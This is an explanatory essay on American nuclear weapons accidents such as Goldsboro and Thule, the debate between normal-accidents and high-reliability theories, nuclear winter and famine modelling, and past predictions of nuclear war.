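A crash can easily set off the ordinary explosive inside a nuclear weapon, but it is much harder for a crash to produce a nuclear yield, meaning energy from fission or fusion. In most designs, a layer of chemical explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. Detonators around the layer fire at the same instant, and the shock wave squeezes the core evenly until it can sustain a chain reaction. Reese explains in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a source document for a military medical course, that a fire or impact that sets off the explosive at a single point cannot squeeze the core evenly. The shock comes from one side and destroys the device. This may spread plutonium dust over a wide area, which is dangerous mainly to people who inhale it.

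Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if an explosion that starts at any one point will not produce a nuclear yield. One-point safety does not protect against all the detonators firing together, as they would over a target. In *Accidents and the bomb* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how a fire could cause this by melting the solder on a circuit board and connecting the batteries to the firing switch.

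The arming sequence, a series of switches between the batteries and the detonators, protects against that. Most of the switches close only in conditions that a real attack would produce. One closes when a cable pulls free as the bomb leaves the aircraft, another closes when the air pressure changes, and a timer has to run. At least one switch requires a deliberate human action. Coded locks, which American engineers call permissive action links, instead guard against a thief or a disobedient crew by preventing a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

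Early American bombs had a simpler safeguard, because crews usually kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the core built in and were always ready. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". Engineers at Sandia, a laboratory that works on the safety and firing systems of American weapons, were less confident. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a 1959 Sandia study called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", since a perfectly safe weapon would not be ready for war.

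### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the plane broke up in the air. Three of the eight crew died. The aircraft was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons (four million tonnes of TNT), more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

One of them went through almost the whole arming sequence. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a Sandia review from 1987 that gives the steps:

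1. The twisting of the bomb bay pulled out a safety pin that the crew were supposed to withdraw with a cord from the cockpit. This armed a generator in the bomb.
2. The bomb fell out of the aircraft, a cable pulled free, and the generator supplied power.
3. Pressure switches operated on the way down.
4. The parachute opened, the timer ran, and the batteries came on.
5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

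The bomb did not explode because its ready-safe switch was still in the "safe" position. Only a 28-volt signal from the cockpit was supposed to move that switch, and nobody had sent one.

The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its ready-safe switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still in the ground, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

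In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the accident. He corrected several errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed about the danger. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that he found three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. KVPR (2013) quotes him as saying that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe.

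Specialists still argue over how to describe the near miss. In a film made for Sandia's own staff, engineers remark that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that every switch but one operated. The National Security Archive at first thought that the second bomb had come closest to exploding, but changed its account after hearing from Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had spent six years on the subject. Some accounts contain plain errors, such as the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), which gives each bomb a yield of 24 megatons, six times the real figure.

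Even if the bomb worked as designed, its last switch was not dependable. According to the Sandia film, someone or something had operated such a switch by mistake in about thirty incidents. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. The second bomb is more worrying because the crash moved the same part that had saved the first. It was partly luck that neither bomb suffered all the faults at once. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told officials in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance".

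### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

One-point safety seems to have worked at Palomares, but the accident was still serious. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above this Spanish village, killing seven men. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home for storage. A third bomb fell into the Mediterranean, and searchers took almost three months to recover it.

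The B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 was there as a safety measure. Thule had a radar station used to detect Soviet missiles, and the Air Force kept a bomber circling overhead so that, if contact with the station failed, commanders could find out whether a cable had broken or a war had begun. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that nobody in the Pentagon had imagined this aircraft crashing and its bombs exploding. An explosion there would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack. The plane's four bombs broke up on the ice and spread radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion.

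In September 1980, an airman doing routine maintenance on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that fell 70 feet and caused a fuel leak, according to NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. The missile later exploded, killing one person and throwing its nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards into a ditch. The warhead's safety devices worked. The Air Force had detailed maintenance procedures, but they did not prevent a dropped tool from destroying the missile.

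### How many accidents there have been

The Pentagon's list contains 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980. An event counts as an accident if, for example, a weapon burns, is lost, or contaminates its surroundings. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the total rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and that the list still omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. Lesser mishaps were far more common. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

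These totals overstate how often a nuclear explosion was possible. In 12 of the first 13 accidents on the Pentagon's list, no bomb had its nuclear capsule in place, and in one of those the aircraft was carrying only capsules. That leaves at most 20 accidents in which a nuclear explosion was conceivable.

Much less is known about other countries. The Perry Project believes they have had many more accidents, but outsiders cannot check this for the Soviet Union, which eventually built the largest arsenal. McNamara thought it unlikely that the Soviets were spending as much as the Americans to prevent an accidental launch. If he was right, the American record may be better than the Soviet one.

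### Sagan's test of two theories

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses this record to test two theories about organizations that run dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that a well-designed organization can prevent serious accidents by adding backups, learning from its mistakes and training its members in a strict culture of safety. Purcell's review of the book (2004) gives American aircraft carriers as the example that the theory's supporters favour.

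In his normal accidents theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Sagan added politics to the theory. Commanders protect their careers and budgets, and blaming an operator is easier than changing a procedure, so operators have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

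American nuclear forces were a hard test for the pessimistic theory because they had money, discipline and strong civilian control. Even so, Sagan found more near-accidents than experts had recognized. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at its Vandenberg base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test, and no one considered how this might look to Moscow. At the Malmstrom base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Sagan used Thule as an example of a backup that created a new danger.

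Defenders of high reliability theory can point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Kenneth Waltz, who debates Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, expects new nuclear states to be careful too, because they have every incentive to be. Sagan called their good safety record "the lull before the storm", but the disaster he expected has not happened. His evidence about learning is stronger, because it does not depend on how close any event came to disaster. An organization that alters evidence cannot learn much from its mistakes. Wellerstein reports a similar failure in which the Air Force, after a while, no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident.

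Sagan's results weaken the optimistic theory's claim that backups and experience reliably make a system safe, though they do not prove that a catastrophe was inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also conclude in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that research on high reliability has limited use for complex, high-risk systems, although they would replace it with a whole-system approach to safety.

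### What changed afterwards

Accidents did lead to some real learning, though it was slow. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, where its conventional explosive wrecked a family's house. The Air Force then ordered crews to lock their bombs in place, which made accidental drops less likely but, according to the Center for Defense Information, increased the hazard in a crash. Engineers later built a rack that crews could lock and unlock in flight and that stayed locked if it failed. After Goldsboro, Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up an existing programme to remove the cords attached to the safety pins.

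The accidents at Palomares and Thule had larger effects. In 1968 the United States ended its airborne alert, partly because of them and partly because the patrols were expensive and missiles had made them less necessary. A safety review also set a new standard. According to the National Security Archive, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons was to be no greater than one in a million per year.

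To meet such standards, engineers developed a system of strong and weak links. The strong links are switches that close only when they receive a unique signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The weak links are parts that the detonators cannot work without, and they are built to fail in a fire or crash before the strong links do. Newer weapons also use an explosive that does not go off on impact or in a fire.

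But older weapons remained in service. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found they could not predict how any weapon in the stockpile would behave in certain accidents. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had yet occurred. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of appeal to experience. Sandia still named four weapons that needed urgent attention, and the Pentagon accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979.

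Better switches do not prevent every kind of mistake. In August 2007 a crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were real. According to NTI, the Air Force took a day and a half to notice that the warheads were missing.

### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, was a planned explosion and so not a weapons accident in the usual sense, but the bomb produced 15 megatons when its designers had expected about six.

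The usual explanation is a reaction in the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. But most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the very fast neutrons from fusion broke up the lithium-7 as well, producing much more tritium.

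*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes how little physicists knew about this reaction. A paper published on the day of the test put the reaction's likelihood at about a seventh of the modern value, though it considered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had a new estimate based mostly on existing measurements, which suggests that the designers could have made a more accurate estimate if they had thought the question important.

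Radioactive fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet, in *Castle Bravo* (2013), count about 665 overexposed islanders and call the test the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. The fallout also sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), the island of Rongelap became uninhabitable.

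The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares this error with a 1946 calculation of whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life. The physicists concluded correctly that it could not. Nielsen is glad that scientists were wrong about the lithium and not about the atmosphere. The lithium error, which no safety switch could have corrected, shows that excellent scientists can miss a danger because they have dismissed its cause as unimportant, though it does not show that the 1946 calculation was unreliable.

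### From an accident to ruin

Nuclear weapons have burned, fallen and broken up in accidents, and in at least one case a single switch prevented a full nuclear explosion. These accidents do not show how likely such an explosion was. If each of the 20 relevant American accidents had carried a 5 percent chance of one, the chance that none occurred would still have been 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The absence of any such explosion therefore rules out a very high risk per accident, but not a risk of 5 percent, which most people would find alarming.

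Wellerstein estimates that a four-megaton explosion at Goldsboro would have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly a thousand square miles. That would have been a terrible disaster, but it would not have ruined civilization. Castle Bravo was almost four times as powerful, and its damage, though lasting, was confined to one region.

An accident could lead to ruin only by starting a war. Sandia's 1959 study warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war", and in 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, said he hoped both sides could prevent this but could not be certain. Whether an accident looked like an attack would have depended largely on where and when it happened. Wellerstein thinks a single bomb exploding in North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would have looked odd as a first strike. An explosion at Thule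 would have been far harder to interpret, because it would have destroyed both a station built to detect an attack and the aircraft monitoring that station. The United States stopped those flights in 1968, but according to Sagan the Air Force continued to plan for resuming them in a crisis.

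## Climate and famine models of nuclear war

An accidental explosion at Goldsboro would have poisoned one region, but whether a large nuclear war would ruin civilization depends mostly on what would happen to people far from any target. The main reason to fear for them is nuclear winter, a global cooling that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere.

Scientists estimate the effects of nuclear war on climate and food through a chain of calculations. They start with the number of cities hit, then estimate how much fuel burns, how much soot the fires produce, and how much of that soot rises above the weather, where it can stay for years and block sunlight. From this they estimate how much the surface cools, how far harvests shrink, whether governments keep exporting food, and how many people starve. An error in the fire estimates therefore carries through to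 the famine estimates. Scientists understand the middle of the chain, from high-altitude soot to cooling, much better than either end.

### The main estimates

The first full calculation of nuclear war's effect on the climate appeared in 1983. It is known as TTAPS, after the surname initials of Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. Their baseline was a US-Soviet war with a total yield of about 5,000 megatons. They estimated that the fires would send up about 225 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of smoke, including about 70 Tg of soot, the black carbon that absorbs sunlight most strongly. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds or oceans. It predicted temperatures of 15 to 25 degrees Celsius below zero in the middle of the continents.

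Larger studies soon followed. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), a history of the dispute, reports that these studies softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general conclusion. A column model cannot show how the oceans, which hold a great deal of heat, warm the land.

Interest faded after the Cold War and returned in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and colleagues applied a modern NASA climate model to two wars. In the smaller one, India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. In the model, this puts 5 Tg (5 million tonnes) of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the average global temperature falls by about 1.25°C. In the larger one, a war between the United States and Russia produces 150 Tg of soot, and temperatures fall by 7 to 8°C and stay low for years. For comparison, the world was about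 5°C colder than today during the last ice age.

Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a more detailed model that let soot particles grow and clump together. The soot fell out faster than in the 2007 model, but the cooling in the first few years was somewhat greater, with summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The cooling in their simulation begins within weeks and is deepest two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel.

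Both simulations began with 150 Tg of soot already high in the air, so the agreement between the two models is good evidence about how the climate would respond to that soot but no evidence about whether fires would put that much there.

### Targets and yields

Outsiders do not know the real war plans, so researchers have to assume how many cities burn, and the soot estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The 150 Tg of soot in the recent studies is more than twice the TTAPS figure, although the war behind it, with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, has less than a tenth of the explosive power. Much of the difference probably comes from targeting. In TTAPS, about 20 percent of the weapons were aimed at urban or industrial areas, while in the newer scenario all 4,400 hit cities.

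The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report that the US Congress ordered, proposes four scenarios for future research:

- a large war between major powers, with 2,000 warheads, modelled on the United States and Russia
- a moderate one with 400, modelled on the United States and China
- a regional one with 150, modelled on India and Pakistan
- a single explosion, by which a state shows that it is willing to use nuclear weapons

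The report assumes that countries would use about half of their weapons, because some would be in reserve, under maintenance or already destroyed. It also assumes that they would aim mostly at military targets outside cities. In the largest scenario, 400 of the 2,000 warheads explode in or near urban areas, and in the regional scenario, 20 of the 150 do.

These 400 warheads have a combined yield of 88 megatons, a fifth of the 440 megatons that fall on cities in the 150 Tg scenario. If soot rose in proportion to the yield used on cities, the committee's largest war would produce about 30 Tg. This crude estimate ignores fires outside cities, and the committee allows that the number of warheads could be more than double its figure or less than half. But it suggests that 150 Tg is the result of a war in which both sides set out to burn cities. Such a war is possible, since leaders under attack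 may not keep to plans that spare cities. The committee gives no probability for any of its scenarios.

### Fuel and soot

To estimate emissions, the National Academies recommend a formula that scientists first used for burning vegetation:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × fraction of fuel burned × soot per kilogram of fuel burned.

The area burned depends partly on the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge under one column of rising air, which pulls in wind from all sides. The fire stays in place and burns nearly everything. In a conflagration, the wind drives a front of flame across the city. A common rule is that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings in the area burning at once, a light wind, and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The committee knew of no climate study that had applied this rule. Most climate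 studies treat every explosion as starting a firestorm, which the committee considers unlikely. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but burned only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because of hills, firebreaks and a shortage of fuel.

Estimates of the fuel in a city vary widely. Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, had about 156 kilograms per square metre, and Hiroshima had about 39. TTAPS assumed 100 for city centres and 30 for the rest of the urban area. A 1991 survey of American cities found averages of 14 to 21, although some districts hold much more. An older study on Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* page reported the view that American and Soviet cities contained too little fuel for firestorms to be likely. Toon's group estimates fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person. Other researchers examined Washington district by district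 and found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person.

The last term in the formula is the amount of soot produced per kilogram of fuel. Toon and colleagues used 20 grams. Measurements of burning buildings suggest about 8 grams, and forest fires produce only about half a gram. Burning oil has produced 39 to 53 grams, so a city with refineries and fuel depots could produce more soot per kilogram than buildings alone.

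Hiroshima provides a rough check on the 5 Tg estimate, since the India–Pakistan scenario uses bombs of the same size. The firestorm covered about 11.7 square kilometres. At 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, that area held about 450,000 tonnes, which would make about 9,000 tonnes of soot at Toon's rate. A hundred such fires would produce only 0.9 Tg. To reach 5 Tg, the burned districts would need five or six times as much fuel per square metre as Hiroshima had, which crowded South Asian cities might have. At 11 tonnes of fuel per person, each fire would have to burn an area where about 230,000 people live, which is plausible in the densest districts. But if the fires produced soot only at the rate measured for burning buildings, the total would be about 2 Tg.

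### How high the smoke rises

Soot affects the global climate only if it rises high enough. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow usually remove particles within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it starts at about 7 kilometres over the poles and as high as 20 over the equator. It has almost no rain, and particles stay there for one to several years. Sunlight heats the dark soot particles, which warm the air around them, and the warm air rises and carries the soot with it, so smoke that stops in the upper troposphere may reach the stratosphere later.

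The main dispute about nuclear winter is over how high the soot rises. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same India–Pakistan war as Robock and Toon, with 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on each side. Robock's group had assumed the height at which the soot entered the atmosphere, whereas Reisner's group calculated it by simulating a burning city district. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below Robock's 5 Tg, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it. The resulting cooling was slight, and Reisner's group concluded that significant global cooling from such a war was highly unlikely.

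Reisner's team also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed in the upper troposphere, as Robock had done, and got a similar cooling. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether soot reaches that altitude, and very little about its effects once there.

The similar soot totals are misleading because the two groups' fires release very different amounts of heat, and heat carries smoke upward. According to a later study, Reisner's group assumed only about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, on the grounds that Indian and Pakistani cities are built of concrete. The group then counted all the burned carbon as soot. The National Academies describe this as an upper bound and equate it to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, fifty times Toon's rate. Producing 5 Tg of soot at Toon's rate requires burning 250 million tonnes of fuel, while producing 3.7 Tg at Reisner's rate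 requires only a few million.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had based its fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, which had too little to burn for a firestorm to form, so the result was a poor guide to a dense city. They also objected that other scientists could not easily obtain the data and code to check the work. The Los Alamos team answered that Robock's assumptions were too pessimistic. It ran another case with more than 700 kilograms of fuel per square metre, over four times the figure for Hamburg. This produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but apparently only about 6 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere.

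That run is the best answer to the complaint about fuel, but it comes from a single fire model that outsiders have not reproduced. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the weapons laboratory in Livermore tested different amounts of fuel. With about 10 kilograms per square metre, Reisner's figure, the smoke stayed low and had no global effect. Fires with far more fuel put smoke into the upper troposphere, and the more smoke reached that height, the greater the effect on the climate. Weather also affects how high the smoke rises. The National Academies explain that moist air can raise a plume by several kilometres, because condensing water releases heat, while strong wind lowers it.

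Ross argues that the dispute follows institutional interests. In his account, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, have generally doubted it. He also criticizes the laboratories for not working with civilian scientists. His argument is a reason to check the Los Alamos results independently, but it is not evidence of how much fuel there is in Lahore. The Livermore study also fits his pattern poorly, since it found that severe effects were possible if there was enough fuel. The civilian side also has a weakness. Jehn, who regards the likely climate effects as severe, points out that a small number of researchers did most of the work and that many studies reuse the same model data.

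### Evidence from real fires

Early in 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan and others had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon. The sky darkened and temperatures fell under the smoke, but most of it stayed below about 6 kilometres and soon washed out, and the monsoon was not disrupted. Critics still cite this failed prediction against nuclear winter as a whole. The fires showed that even very black smoke does not always lift itself into the stratosphere, but they did not test the effects of a firestorm, because the wells burned separately and never formed a single large column of rising air.

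Large wildfires have since shown that self-lofting occurs. Fires in western Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019–20 created thunderclouds that carried smoke to the edge of the stratosphere or into it. Between January and March 2020, satellites observed Australian smoke rising from 14 to 30 kilometres as sunlight heated it, with some reaching 35 kilometres. The smoke spread around the world and lasted for months, as the nuclear-winter models predict.

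These fires were very small tests, however. Each put between 0.3 and 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, and only about 2 percent of that was soot. That is at most about 0.02 Tg of soot, or 1/250 of the 5 Tg in Robock's regional war. The smoke's composition also gives some reason to doubt the larger estimates, because most of it was organic material, which absorbs less sunlight than soot. Some nuclear-war simulations assume pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer, but nobody knows what mixture a burning modern city would produce.

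The National Academies used the Australian fires to estimate how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. They calculated that the fires produced about 7.5 Tg of particles and that roughly a quarter rose that high, with an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate. That fraction is well above the 6 percent in Reisner's firestorm, but given the uncertainty, the two figures do not clearly conflict.

All the world's vegetation fires together release about 2 to 4 Tg of soot in a normal year, not much less than the India–Pakistan scenario releases in a week. They cause no nuclear winter because nearly all of their soot stays low in the atmosphere. A large amount of soot is therefore harmless to the global climate unless the fires are intense enough to lift it higher.

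### From cooling to famine

If several teragrams of soot reached the stratosphere, the world would almost certainly cool. Scientists have measured cooling after volcanic eruptions that put reflective particles in the stratosphere for a few years. The National Academies call the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" compared with the rest of the chain. The size of the cooling is less certain, because no eruption in the satellite era has come close to blocking as much sunlight as 150 Tg of soot would.

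The most ambitious attempt to estimate famine deaths from the cooling is a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. They used the temperature, rainfall and sunlight from earlier climate simulations to run models of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and of ocean fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed once it had used up its stored food.

| Soot (Tg) | War | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
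|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

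With 5 Tg of soot, calories from crops fall by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 47 Tg they fall by up to half, and with 150 Tg by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Countries far from the equator suffer most because their growing seasons are already short. Fish cannot make up the difference, since wild-caught sea fish supply only about half a percent of the world's calories.

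The death estimates depend on several further assumptions. Xia and colleagues assume that all international trade in food stops and that farmers adapt very little. They use the 2010 world population, about 6.7 billion. For the figures in the table, people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock, and the animals get the rest. Each country divides its food to keep as many people as possible alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. If people also ate all the food that households now waste, the number without food in the worst case would fall only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

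Trade makes a much larger difference in the smaller wars. The same study found that even with 47 Tg of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home, and shared food equally across the world. The 2.5 billion famine deaths in that scenario would result from how people distributed food as well as from the cold. A 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues found that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths after a nuclear war. Adaptations include moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed, and growing protein from microbes in tanks.

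Governments would probably continue some food shipments but would be unlikely to share equally, so neither extreme is a forecast. Jehn, who wrote with help from an organization that promotes such emergency foods, sees trade and cooperation as the main obstacles, and points to the rice crisis of 2007–08 as a small example of how trade bans can spread. Researchers have barely studied how countries could keep trading after a nuclear war.

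Xia's calculation also covers only the effects of soot. Radioactive contamination, wrecked ports and power stations, and the loss of fertilizer and pesticides would make the famine worse. One study that Jehn cites finds that losing such supplies could by itself cut production by up to 70 percent. No one has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, though trials of plants grown under such light were still under way in February 2026.

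### How uncertain the whole chain is

The National Academies committee set out to judge the entire chain, but it ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any of its four scenarios. Its task excluded radioactive fallout, so the report is not a full account of what a nuclear war would do, and the omission is not evidence that fallout would be minor. The National Academies disclose that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the study. Most of the committee's members came from universities and research organizations.

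The committee found serious gaps at nearly every stage. The number and location of explosions would depend on choices made during the war. Maps of urban fuel are poor, and fire models do not handle collapsed buildings well, though rubble may smother a fire, or smoulder and restart it. Scientists do not know how much soot would wash out of the air as it rose. Ecosystem models have mostly dealt with slow warming, so they may simulate the effects of sudden cold poorly. Nobody can predict with confidence how people would then panic, migrate, hoard and trade. The National Academies stress that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next.

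The committee's main recommendation is to compare models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Several groups would run the same scenarios through different models, first for fires and smoke, then for climate, crops and food supply, and see where the results differ. This would address the greatest weakness in the present evidence, because agreement among studies that use the same soot estimate does little to confirm their results. At the study's launch, the committee also advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

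That is sensible advice for estimating what a typical war would do, but the extreme cases matter most for a question about ruin, and the uncertainty includes worse results as well as milder ones. A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues that analysts have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody can yet assess all of them together.

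Research in 2026 has added detail but has not settled the dispute about soot. Jehn reports one study's finding that the ground would freeze deep enough to disrupt drinking-water supplies across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere, an effect that earlier work had missed. He also says that estimates of how well modern cities would burn still range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war began work in 2025 and is due to report by September 2027. It will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

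### Famine, collapse and extinction

Famine, collapse and extinction are different possible outcomes of nuclear winter, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others, though people often speak of nuclear winter as the end of the world.

The models give good support to the claim that if a war put tens of teragrams of soot into the stratosphere and countries stopped trading food, hundreds of millions or billions of people would probably starve. Most of them would be in countries that no bomb had hit. Landau-Taylor's figure of a hundred million deaths is far too low for such a war. It is less certain that a war would put that much soot into the stratosphere. A large war fought mainly against military targets might produce much less, and if Reisner is right about how fires behave, even burning cities might not send much soot that high.

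The models do not support the claim that nuclear war would cause human extinction. In Xia's worst case, about a billion people still have enough to eat. Australia does relatively well because its wheat harvest changes little or even grows, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, though both might receive many refugees. These results assume orderly rationing, so the real number of survivors could be smaller. But extinction would require every surviving population to die out, including those on distant islands with food, and no model shows how that would happen. One study does predict a mass extinction after a nuclear war, but of species in general rather than humans in particular. The long-term climate is also unknown, since most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years. The National Academies mention that spreading ice and snow might reflect enough sunlight to prolong the cold.

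Collapse is the hardest of the three to judge. A war that killed most of humanity and destroyed much of the Northern Hemisphere's industry would almost certainly bring down many governments and economies. Ruin also requires that civilization never recover, which the climate and food models do not address. They estimate the calories available for a decade or so, but not whether survivors could keep electricity, medicine and literacy going, or how long their descendants would take to rebuild. If a billion people survived with farmland, books and some working machinery, recovery seems more likely than not. But no civilization has ever lost so many people in two years, and no existing model can reliably estimate the chance that it would never recover.

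## Predictions and estimates of the chance of nuclear war

Models of climate and famine can estimate what a nuclear war would do, but not how likely one is. Several prominent people once gave a date for nuclear war or called it "certain", and critics now cite their predictions as evidence that the whole fear was exaggerated. Others have tried to estimate a probability, which is harder to refute or support.

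### Predictions of certain war

In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if governments did not accept a restriction on nuclear arms and there was no agreement on tests. He thought governments could accept such a restriction. Otherwise, he expected the arms race to accelerate and China and several other states to have bombs within six years. The political scientist John Mueller reports the "certainty" in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), but a longer extract in his earlier *Quiet Cataclysm* (1995) shows that it was conditional.

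Events did not exactly follow either path. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground and the world's stock of weapons kept growing. The weapons spread more slowly than Snow expected, or than John F. Kennedy feared in 1960, when he said that ten, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election. Five countries had one by then, including China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, and nine do now. Snow's forecast mostly failed, since the arms race continued and no bomb went off except in tests, but the partial test ban and the slower spread make the failure less clear-cut than the short version suggests.

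In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government that controlled all the major weapons. None of these happened. The peaceful end of the Cold War might count as unforeseeable, but an exception that broad would excuse almost any failed forecast. Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, said in 1945 that a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without one. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. He gave no date, but his prediction also looks wrong after 47 years without a nuclear war.

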